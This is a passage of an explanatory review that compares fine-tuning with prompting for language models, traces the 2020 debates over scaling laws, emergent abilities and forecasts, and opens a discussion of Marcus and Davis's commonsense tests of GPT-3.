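| T-Few, fine-tuned on the examples | 11 billion | 72.4% | $1.1\times10^{12}$ |

Training T-Few for a task took half an hour on one graphics processor and cost about $2. The training used about as much computation as 20 queries to GPT-3 with a full prompt, so beyond roughly that number of queries, fine-tuning took less computation overall.

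The table doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning on a few dozen examples, because T0, unlike GPT-3, had already been trained on many labelled examples of other tasks. The 5.5-point gain from T0 to T-Few is the fairer measure. T0 did worse with the examples in its prompt than with no examples, so fine-tuning was clearly the better way to use them for this model.

RAFT is a stricter test because it leaves no spare labels for adjusting the method. It has 11 practical classification tasks, each with 50 labelled examples and hidden test answers. T-Few scored 75.8% on it, people 73.5% and GPT-3 62.7%. All of these tests used classification or multiple-choice tasks, and Liu, Tam and colleagues left summarising and other kinds of writing for later work.

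### Do fine-tuned models cope worse with unfamiliar data?

Brown and colleagues had warned that a fine-tuned model may do well on questions like its training examples but badly on data that differ systematically from them, a failure of out-of-distribution generalisation. In several later studies, prompted models held up better when the data changed, which seemed to confirm the warning. But most of these studies compared a prompted GPT-3 with a fine-tuned model 1/500th its size, so the difference could have come from size alone.

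Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) removed this difference in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They used seven OPT models, which resemble GPT-3 and range from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They gave each model 16 labelled examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and repeated each experiment with ten random samples. The examples came from either RTE or MNLI, which test whether one text implies another.

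The unfamiliar data came from HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shared words to judge whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" contains every word of "The judge thanked the lawyer" but doesn't imply it. A model that predicts an implication whenever the words overlap will get this wrong. The table shows how many points higher the fine-tuned model scored on HANS on average.

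| Fine-tuned model | Prompted model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |
| 125 million | 30 billion | −11 | −7 |

At equal size, fine-tuning did better than prompting or about the same. Below 6.7 billion parameters, the two methods were within three points of each other. Mosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern with Pythia, another family of models, where fine-tuning was six points ahead at the largest size. Anyone who saw only the last row, which resembles the earlier studies, would conclude instead that fine-tuning generalises badly.

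They also concluded that fine-tuning beat prompting even at 30 billion parameters, but that conclusion is less secure. Fine-tuning produces a series of versions of a model as training proceeds, and their main comparison used whichever version did best on HANS itself. The figures in the table come from versions chosen on ordinary RTE or MNLI questions, and with those versions fine-tuning has no advantage at 30 billion. The researchers found that 50 HANS questions were enough to pick a good version, but a user with only 16 labelled examples wouldn't have another 50.

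Brown and colleagues' warning does hold for small models. When Mosbach and colleagues gave the smallest models more training data, their scores rose on familiar questions but stayed low on HANS. With larger models, more data improved both scores. Results also varied widely between samples of 16 examples with both methods, so fine-tuning on that little data isn't predictable either.

### Teaching a model new facts

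Fine-tuning generalises worse than prompting when the aim is to teach a model new information. Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements that gave an invented celebrity's name followed by a description. The models could not supply the name when given the description, a failure known as the reversal curse.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared fine-tuning with putting all the statements in the prompt. The model had to choose the right name from four, so guessing would get 25%. It was almost always right with the statements in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them. The fine-tuned model had learned to favour names it had been trained to produce, whatever the question, and the right answers were not among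 them.

The gap was smaller in another test by Lampinen and colleagues. They built an artificial body of knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words such as "gruds" for dogs, and spread it over 2,200 short articles. Fine-tuning on these articles produced some correct reversals, perhaps because related facts in other articles supported the same conclusion. Prompting was still better on reversals and on conclusions that combine two facts. Neither method did well when the articles gave only one fact about a category.

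They also improved fine-tuning by first asking a model to read the training statements and write out what follows from them, including the reversals, and then adding these conclusions to the training data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as prompting on the celebrity test and often better on the others. The extra training data is also a one-time expense, whereas a user who puts thousands of statements in a prompt pays for them with every query.

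These results are compatible with Mosbach and colleagues' findings because the two studies tested different things. An OPT model with 13 billion parameters probably already has some ability to judge implication, and 16 examples only have to bring it out. The celebrities in the Gemini tests were invented, so the model could learn about them only from the new data. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models, and in a smaller version prompting did worse than plain fine-tuning on some kinds of question. Their results still suggest putting new facts in the prompt where they fit, and using fine-tuning mainly to change how a model performs a task.

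### BERT against newer models

Fine-tuned models of BERT's generation remain competitive at sorting text into fixed categories. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared three of them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted with and without examples. The scores below are macro F1, which is almost the same as the percentage correct on the two film-review tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best prompted model in every case.

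| Test | Labelled training examples | Best fine-tuned model | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: is a long film review positive? | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| SST-2: is a phrase from a film review positive? | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| AG News: which of 4 topics is a news item about? | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| DBPedia: which of 14 categories does an entry belong to? | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

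The fine-tuned models did relatively well where the answer depends partly on a convention. A story about a technology company's profits could be filed under business or technology, and a model can learn from 120,000 labelled examples which the dataset's makers preferred. A few examples in a prompt can't convey much of this. The largest gap in the table may therefore be due more to the labels than to differences in how well the models understand the news.

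The SST-2 scores aren't comparable with the 95.6% that GPT-3 got in 2021, because Valdes Gonzalez took his test items from the original training set. Both prompted models were also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. On all four tests, though, the best fine-tuned model left less than six points for a stronger model to gain, and some of the remaining errors are probably due to debatable labels.

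The models differed much more in cost than in accuracy. At January 2026 prices, a million SST-2 queries cost about $8 with BERT and $600 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 using a few-shot prompt. Examples in the prompt weren't always worth paying for. On IMDB, they raised Claude's score by 0.03 points and its cost from $1,175 to $2,120 per million queries. BERT typically responded faster on SST-2, but GPT-4o was faster on the long IMDB reviews, at 0.34 seconds compared with 0.48.

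Fine-tuning and prompting can be combined. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a fine-tuned relative of BERT sorts answers to a survey question by topic and passes an answer to GPT-3.5 only when its own confidence is below 50%. The combination reached an F1 score of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of sending every answer to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is several years old, but the arrangement doesn't depend on which large model handles the hard cases.

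### How many queries pay for fine-tuning?

Suppose a company wants to sort short film reviews and has no labelled data. If preparing a fine-tuned model costs $F$, and a query costs $c_p$ with a prompted model and $c_t$ with the fine-tuned one, fine-tuning pays for itself after $n$ queries:

$$n=\frac{F}{c_p-c_t}$$

Valdes Gonzalez measured SST-2 prompts at about 73 tokens without examples and 151 with them, and the answer can be a single token. BERT used a small cloud server for 0.147 seconds per query, so at $53 per million seconds, a million queries cost $7.79. For the prompted models, the table uses OpenAI's August 2026 prices. ChangeRadar lists these as $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4 mini, and $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5.

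A million few-shot queries to GPT-5.4 mini therefore cost 151 × $0.75 + $4.50 ≈ $118, which is $110 more than with BERT. If labelling several thousand reviews and training the model costs $1,000 in all, the company breaks even after 1,000 ÷ 110 ≈ 9.1 million queries.

| Prompted model | Cost per million queries | Break-even if preparation costs $1,000 | Break-even if it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
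| GPT-5.4 mini, no examples | $59 | 19 million | 194 million |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with examples | $118 | 9.1 million | 91 million |
| GPT-5.5, no examples | $395 | 2.6 million | 26 million |
| GPT-5.5, with examples | $785 | 1.3 million | 13 million |

At 10,000 reviews a day, the company would need two and a half years to recover $1,000 compared with prompting GPT-5.4 mini with examples, but only nine days at a million reviews a day. Fine-tuning has a greater advantage on longer texts. With full-length IMDB reviews, whose few-shot prompts are about 611 tokens long, the company would recover the $1,000 after roughly 2.3 million queries.

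The preparation costs are assumptions, and they are mostly for people's time, since the computation for training costs only a few dollars. The table's figures for prompting are for a model that answers without writing out its reasoning first. Writing out reasoning would add output tokens and favour BERT. The table also leaves out discounts for repeated prompt text. These would favour prompting, but OpenAI has usually offered them only for much longer prompts.

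BERT's cost per review also depends on how busy the server is. If the company rents the same server around the clock, it pays about $137 a month regardless of how many reviews arrive. GPT-5.4 mini can process nearly 1.2 million few-shot queries for that amount. Below that monthly volume, prompting would be cheaper even if fine-tuning BERT cost nothing.

### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

For a while, companies could fine-tune a large model themselves. OpenAI opened a self-serve fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and thousands of organisations used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. In May 2026, OpenAI began to close the service, first to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model and then, in July, to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027.

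Sawers (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* that OpenAI explained the decision by saying more advanced models had made fine-tuning less necessary. This fits the history of instruction tuning, since many customers had fine-tuned models to get a particular format or tone, and newer models can often follow a request for one. But a company's decision to drop a product is weak evidence about which method works better, because it also depends on running costs and what else the company wants to sell. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers and said hundreds of them had run trillions of tokens through their fine-tuned versions.

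Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 with OpenAI will lose their fine-tuned models on 14 January 2027, when the company shuts down the originals. Customers who only prompted the originals must also switch, but they can retest their prompts on a newer model, while the parameters learned in fine-tuning are useless without the original. A company that fine-tuned BERT on its own computers can keep running it indefinitely, because it holds all the parameters.

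## Did GPT-3's results show that larger models would become more capable?

GPT-3's results were strong evidence that larger models would predict text better, but weaker evidence about which abilities would improve and how soon. Later models did become much more capable, including at abstract reasoning, where one of the sharpest critics of the GPT-3 paper had expected little progress. But size was only one cause, and by 2026 much of the progress came from better training methods, some of which leave the measured loss unchanged.

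### The power law

Four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a model's loss depends on its scale. Most of them worked at OpenAI, and several went on to work on GPT-3. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. With plenty of data and training time, the loss followed a power law:

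$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},\qquad N_c\approx 8.8\times10^{13}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $N$ is the number of parameters. Doubling $N$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}\approx0.95$, a reduction of about 5%. Going from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion should lower the loss by about 30%. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of training text and the amount of computation. The exponent for computation was only 0.050, which means that halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation. The shape of the network, such as its depth or width, made little difference. They had no good theory to explain these findings.

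GPT-3 was a test of these laws well outside the range Kaplan and colleagues had measured. Brown and colleagues reported that the trend continued with only small deviations as computation increased by another factor of about 100. GPT-3's loss was about 1.73, which means it gave the true next token an average probability of about 18% (geometric mean).

The law can't hold forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable and the loss therefore can't reach zero. Kaplan and colleagues also found that their laws for computation and data eventually contradict each other. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. One petaflop/s-day is about $8.6\times10^{19}$ operations. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about $3\times10^{23}$ operations, which was already fairly close to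 that point, yet the loss curve had hardly bent.

### One average for every ability

The loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular ability. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it 90%, it has more or less learned to add. Its average loss falls by

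$$\frac{\ln 0.90-\ln 0.01}{10{,}000}\approx 0.00045$$

At GPT-3's scale, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 0.09, which is 200 times as much as learning to add would lower it. Someone looking at the loss curve therefore couldn't tell that the model had learned to add. The loss could also fall by 0.09 because the model got slightly better at predicting names, dates and legal boilerplate.

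Kaplan and colleagues warned that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss would lead to better performance on useful tasks. They added that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes, just as smooth growth in the whole economy doesn't show which inventions produced it.

### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* is the best-known case for optimism from 2020. The hypothesis is that intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning rules applied to varied experience on an enormous scale. If so, researchers can expect reasoning and learning to appear as they make a network larger and give it more and harder data, without having to design those abilities into it.

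Branwen's explanation begins with the idea that neural networks learn the easiest solution that works. A network trained on a few thousand sums can do well by memorising them, and it may be able to store tens of thousands of answers in the space that a general method of addition would need. But the web contains far too many sums to memorise. As the training text grows, memorising takes more and more space, and at some point a network that has learned to add makes better predictions for its size. The switch from memorising to adding might be abrupt. Branwen thought the same pressure, applied to many slightly different tasks, had taught GPT-3 to pick up a task from its prompt.

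This is a plausible account of how prediction could produce general methods, but it doesn't establish how much text or how large a network any given ability requires. Branwen relied on the trend for that. He had expected the curves to start bending at around 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 passed that size without a noticeable change. It did so despite what he considered an obsolete design, bad prompts and a way of splitting up text that made arithmetic harder. He concluded that models with trillions of parameters were both affordable and worth building.

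### Fast enough to matter

In his 2021 draft, nostalgebraist set out the enthusiasts' argument in four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding computation and data, without new ideas, so somebody will.
2. The loss might keep falling until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in its training text would have a large share of all human abilities. To predict a textbook on advanced geometry perfectly, for example, it would have to be able to write one.
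4. Lowering the loss makes models smarter fast enough to matter.

He accepted the first three steps and disputed only the last. If a model needs ten times as much computation to become noticeably smarter, developers will soon build it, but if it needs $10^{100}$ times as much, the first three steps are true and have no practical use. The abilities people care about might depend on the last tiny reduction in loss, which no feasible model would ever reach.

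Branwen had acknowledged the same gap. He wrote that the argument from perfect prediction had never convinced him by itself, because perfect prediction might have required more text than exists. He changed his mind because GPT-3 seemed so much more capable than GPT-2. The disagreement was therefore about how to interpret the difference between those two models.

nostalgebraist thought GPT-3 was more reliable than GPT-2 but not smarter in any new way. He had upgraded the model behind his Tumblr bot three times, from 774 million parameters to 6.1 billion. He could barely notice each change and couldn't name a single thing that the bot had learned from it. The larger models simply wrote for longer before they stopped making sense.

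He also had a theoretical reason to expect gradual change. Raising the probability of a correct token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss on that token by 0.69, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore rewards a model for fixing its worst weaknesses first. He argued that a model becomes passable at nearly everything while it is still small, then improves steadily across all those tasks as it grows.

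This argument is weaker than it looks, because the loss also depends on how often each kind of token occurs, and a model gains very little from getting better at something rare. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 follow-up, Branwen used this point to reach the opposite conclusion. Facts constantly help a model to predict text, while correct reasoning helps only occasionally, so a model will memorise a huge number of facts before learning to reason would reduce its loss more than memorising further facts. On this view, reasoning should emerge late and could then develop quickly.

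### Flat curves or sudden jumps?

The GPT-3 paper had graphs of score against model size for dozens of tasks, and readers disagreed about what the graphs showed. In the comments on his 2020 post, nostalgebraist said the curves for WiC, MultiRC, ReCoRD, ANLI and most of the reading tests seemed to have nearly flattened by 175 billion parameters, well below the scores of fine-tuned models. He thought the scores for BoolQ, CB and WSC jumped around too much to reveal a trend. He found COPA, translation and a few others more encouraging, but saw no clear path towards human performance on most tasks.

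A commenter called dxu asked how nostalgebraist could tell a curve that had flattened for good from one that would later turn upwards. dxu pointed out that scores on several tasks had not improved until models reached a certain size, and had then risen quickly. On BoolQ, the score was flat between 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters and then jumped. dxu saw similar patterns in arithmetic, CB, RTE, WSC, a reading test called SQuAD, the third round of ANLI and one of the word puzzles. dxu took the unevenness that disappointed nostalgebraist as a sign that larger models were acquiring abilities that smaller ones lacked.

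nostalgebraist went back to the graphs and replied that the jumps were "obviously not distinguishable from noise". For some tasks he was probably right. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

CB's development set has fewer than 60 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of over five points, and a difference of that size between two models is very weak evidence that one is better. But BoolQ has more than 3,000 development questions, so its standard error is below one point. GPT-3 scored about seven points higher on BoolQ than the 13-billion-parameter model, a gap far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions.

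It is harder to tell whether the BoolQ gain was sudden. Each of Brown and colleagues' models was two or three times as large as the one before, except GPT-3 itself, which was 13 times as large as the next largest. With no model in between, we can't tell from the graph whether performance jumped or rose steadily.

Arithmetic is dxu's best example. The 13-billion-parameter model got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while GPT-3 got 80.2%. nostalgebraist accepted this as a real exception, and in 2021 he still called it the only one he knew of. He later added a note that he had written this before learning of BIG-Bench, a crowdsourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Its organisers had shown early results in which scores rose smoothly on two tasks and jumped at around 100 billion parameters on two others.

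### A hundred steps in a row

janus, the user who had tested GPT-3 on sorting lists, explained in a comment on the 2021 draft how smooth progress could produce sudden success. Many tasks require a model to get a series of steps right. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of completing all $n$ steps is $p^n$.

| Accuracy per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
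|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The best of these models is only about ten points better than the worst on a single step, but it usually completes a 100-step task, while the worst almost never does. A company could not use the worst model for such a task but could probably automate it with the best one, given a way to catch the remaining errors.

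nostalgebraist hadn't considered this argument before and took it seriously. But he asked why the quality of ordinary writing doesn't jump too, since a model also writes one token at a time. His answer was that an odd word rarely ruins a text outright, and that even small models choose an acceptable word nearly every time. The effect is dramatic only if growth takes a model through the range where its errors start to become rare, such as from 90% to 99.9% in the table. He suggested that arithmetic might work this way inside the model, with each layer of the network carrying out one step.

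The scoring of arithmetic has a similar effect. A model gets no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. If an answer has three digits and the errors are independent, GPT-3's 80.2% means getting each digit right 93% of the time, because $0.93^3\approx0.80$. A score of 10% means 46% per digit. Doubling the accuracy per digit is still a large improvement, but much less startling than an eightfold rise in correct answers.

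### Emergence and the "mirage"

Researchers at Google, Stanford and DeepMind soon gave such jumps a name. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above it, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the line from smaller models. Their list includes these examples:

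| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 family | 13 billion | $2.3\times10^{22}$ |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1\times10^{23}$ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1\times10^{23}$ |
| Avoiding common false beliefs (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | $5.0\times10^{23}$ |
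| Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | $2.5\times10^{24}$ |

Later results on WiC settle part of the argument between nostalgebraist and dxu. nostalgebraist had listed WiC among the tasks with flat curves, and Brown and colleagues had suspected that it didn't suit a model that reads only from left to right. Google's PaLM also reads from left to right, but it rose clearly above chance when Google scaled it from 62 billion parameters to 540 billion, using about eight times GPT-3's computation. A flat curve in 2020 therefore didn't mean that a larger model of the same kind would fail. The prompt also contributed to GPT-3's poor result, since another commenter on the 2020 post reported that someone had closed half of GPT-3's gap on WiC just by rewriting the prompt.

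In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many such jumps were a "mirage". As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their case, the probability of correct reasoning may rise smoothly with scale, but a score that counts only fully correct answers makes the rise look sudden. When Schaeffer and his colleagues plotted the same results with measures that give partial credit for closer answers, they found mostly smooth curves. They accepted that some jumps might be real.

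Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks where scores jumped suddenly, they found that the loss on the correct answers had already been improving in smaller models that still scored near chance, as Schaeffer and his co-authors would expect. But scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to complete a long answer without a mistake. And Wei and colleagues couldn't use the smooth improvement in loss to predict the model size at which scores would jump.

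Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the mirage explanation on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. They looked at models at many points during training, and used two smooth measures as well as the percentage of correct answers. One was the probability that the model gave to the right choice. The other was the Brier score, which for a single question is

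$$\sum_{j}(y_j-\hat{y}_j)^2$$

Here $\hat{y}_j$ is the probability that the model gives to choice $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the others. On a question with four choices, a model that gives each of them 25% scores 0.75, and one that gives the right answer 100% scores 0. The score should therefore improve gradually if the probability given to the right answer rises gradually. But all three measures stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then began to improve.

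Du and colleagues proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of size. Under their definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This is better than counting parameters, because a small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a large one trained on less. Once researchers know the loss at which an ability appears, they can use the power law to estimate how much computation a model needs to reach that loss, but they can find it only by testing models that already have the ability.

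The mirage argument explains much about arithmetic and other tasks with all-or-nothing scoring, but it doesn't explain these exam results. Even where it applies, the jumps still matter. Someone who needs the right total gets no benefit from a model that has most of the digits right, so for them the useful ability does arrive suddenly. In either case, a benchmark score near chance in 2020 was poor evidence that a larger model would fail, and forecasters who wanted an early warning had to look at finer measures than the score.

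### How the forecasts turned out

Branwen estimated from GPT-3's graphs that benchmarks such as WinoGrande "would fall by 10t parameters", meaning ten trillion. WinoGrande is a large set of pronoun puzzles, each with two possible answers, on which people score about 94%. GPT-3 scored 77.7% with examples in the prompt. Google reported 85.1% for PaLM in 2022 and 90.9% for PaLM 2 in 2023, and OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4.

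Branwen was right that scores would keep climbing towards human level, but models came close with far fewer parameters than he expected. PaLM had 540 billion, and Google described PaLM 2 as significantly smaller. By 2022 he thought that parameter counts would stop growing at about PaLM's size, because new research had shown that developers were better off training on more text.

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, which Lukas Finnveden published in December 2020, is a more careful forecast. He plotted the scores of Brown and colleagues' eight models against their loss, and used Kaplan and colleagues' laws to work out what lower losses would cost. To compare tasks with different chance levels, he rescaled each score $s$ using the score for guessing, $r$, and the maximum, $m$:

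$$\frac{s-r}{m-r}$$

Rescaling scores so that guessing counts as 0% and a perfect score as 100% turns GPT-3's 77.7% on WinoGrande, where guessing gets 50%, into $(77.7-50)/(100-50)\approx55\%$. Finnveden grouped the tests into 11 categories and found that most improved at similar rates, roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the loss. The exceptions were arithmetic and word puzzles, which started improving late and then rose fast, and ANLI, on which GPT-3 had barely begun to improve.

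He extended the results with a straight line, which he thought would be too optimistic above 90%, and with an S-shaped curve that levels off as it approaches the maximum. He preferred the S-shaped curve as a median guess but thought it more likely to be too low than too high. He didn't expect models to master many of the benchmarks within the next hundredfold increase in computation.

WinoGrande scores fit this broad picture. On Finnveden's scale, they rose from 55% for GPT-3 to 70% for PaLM and 82% for PaLM 2, still short of the human level. A precise check is difficult because Google and OpenAI didn't publish how much computation they used for PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Finnveden (2023) also knew GPT-4's scores on only a handful of the tests when he added the two models to his graphs in *PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*.

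Finnveden thought a model that mastered the benchmarks could probably take over a lot of customer service, scheduling and routine research assistance. He expected it to be much worse than humans at many other important tasks, but added that people should prepare for the possibility that "some simple variation would be very capable".

nostalgebraist's forecast was bolder. He wrote in 2021 that the larger language models of the future would be highly impactful but banal. They would automate the routine language tasks that one could almost imagine giving to GPT-3, but wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or really even GPT-2, was not. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, and little would come of it.

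The part about routine tasks has held up well, but the part about reasoning has not. By late 2026 language models were solving research problems in mathematics, which require advanced abstract reasoning. Branwen did better on this point, naming mathematics in 2022 as a field where language models might be close to a sudden breakthrough. He also predicted that large vision models would stop falling for images designed to fool them, but in a 2025 note he wrote that this was still unproven.

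nostalgebraist's reasons have aged better than his conclusion. He described his own thinking as a game between a "babbler", which produces arguments much as GPT-3 does, and a critic, which throws most of them out. GPT-3 had no critic. Once it had written a bad step, the step became part of the text that it had to continue. He therefore suspected that a language model would reason better as one part of a larger system. Reasoning models, which developers train to correct themselves before answering, supply some of what he thought was missing. They do it within a language model, however, which he had doubted would happen.

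### Larger models or better training?

Later successes don't simply confirm the scaling hypothesis, because developers changed much more than size after 2020. Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling up pure prediction was likely to hit limits, and might already be doing so. One problem they described was that the loss gives every token equal weight, whether or not it matters. Another was that a useful assistant has to pursue a goal, not just predict what comes next. They suggested learning from human judgements, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and adding other kinds of data such as images, all of which developers have since done.

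They also changed how they divided computation between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra computation to train a larger model and only a little to train on more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3. Based on the same scaling laws, Finnveden thought that Brown and colleagues had used more text than was efficient for their models.

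In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the advice was wrong. Their model Chinchilla used about as much training computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but it had a quarter of the parameters, was trained on far more text, and performed better. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. GPT-3 was therefore much larger than it needed to be for its training computation, and its parameter count exaggerates how much scale its abilities required.

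Wei and colleagues found further evidence that size was not all that mattered. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 did no better than chance, but a smaller model, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, beat chance with slightly less training computation. They suggested that the reason might be differences in design and better data, including more code and more languages. Similarly, T0 had benefited from instruction tuning at less than a tenth of FLAN's size.

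By 2026 better methods were having an even larger effect. In December, Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study and later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed the company's record. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train.

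That is still up to about 320 times as much as GPT-3. With the exponent of 0.050 from 2020, 320 times the computation would lower the loss by

$$1-320^{-0.05}\approx25\%$$

This is a little less than the 30% that the parameter law gives for the step from GPT-2's size to GPT-3's. Nobody can convert the figure directly into abilities, but the difference between GPT-3 and a Claude model of 2026 is far greater than that between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Even without Kaplan's statement, more computation would have been a poor explanation for it. Computation still matters, however. Kaplan also called it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and researchers need a lot of it to discover better methods.

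Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published the company's loss figures and proposed using them in shared limits on AI development. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect what the model learns afterward, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

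oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists figures for four OpenAI models. The losses are on OpenAI's own scale, so they aren't comparable with GPT-3's 1.73. The index combines results from many tests, and higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
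| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are both general-purpose chat models. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and scores ten points higher, as the enthusiasts of 2020 would have predicted. But o1, a reasoning model with about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. Another reasoning model, o3, beats GPT-4.5 by 12 points despite having a higher loss. Someone in 2020 who knew all four losses would have picked GPT-4.5 as the most capable model and expected almost no difference between the other three.

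## What did the mistakes found by critics prove?

The mistakes that critics collected in 2020 proved that GPT-3 was unreliable at everyday reasoning. They couldn't show how often it failed, because the critics were looking for failures. They were also weak evidence that GPT-3 lacked the relevant knowledge, since a different prompt often produced the right answer. Within two years, a newer version got most of the best-known examples right, although critics could still find many new mistakes.

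### Grape juice and a sawn-off door

OpenAI had not given Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis access to GPT-3, so in August 2020 a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. Most prompts were the beginning of a little story, which GPT-3 had to continue. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 runs. Marcus and Davis judged 71 continuations successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed, meaning nearly right or only just possible.

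In the most famous prompt, you pour some cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. The mixture looks fine, you have a cold and can't smell it, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Grape juice is harmless, and shops sell the two juices already mixed.

Marcus and Davis also tried the story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the grape juice. In one run of each, the drinker ended up in hospital, and they counted all three as successes. These successes look less impressive given that GPT-3 also treated the grape juice as poison. It seems to have matched the pattern of a poisoning story and completed it in the usual way, regardless of what was in the drink.

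In another prompt, you want to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 generated a plan to remove the door by cutting it in half with a table saw and taking away the top half. Most people would tip the table on its side or take its legs off. Half a door would still block the way, and a table saw is built into a workbench, so it can't cut a door that is still on its hinges.

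GPT-3 also handled some prompts that look harder. In one, a hotel keeper gives a walker long directions to a bridge and mentions that anyone who reaches Gloucester, the town with a huge stone Masonic lodge, has gone too far. The walker stops paying attention, then looks up and sees a granite building with a Masonic sign. GPT-3 wrote that the walker was in Gloucester and had gone too far.

In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for *MIT Technology Review*, Marcus and Davis (2020) presented six of the failures and concluded that GPT-3 was "not a reliable interpreter of the world". They thought it had learned how words go together but nothing about what the words refer to, and that more training text would make such a model more fluent without making it trustworthy.

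GPT-3 looks better in the full record than in the article. Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt at two settings, and for at least two of the six examples the other run was a success. GPT-3's other answer for the dining table was to take it apart. In the example where someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, one run produced text about the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. In the other, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis accepted as a sensible outcome. They linked to the full list but left both successes out of the article.

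### Why the totals meant almost nothing

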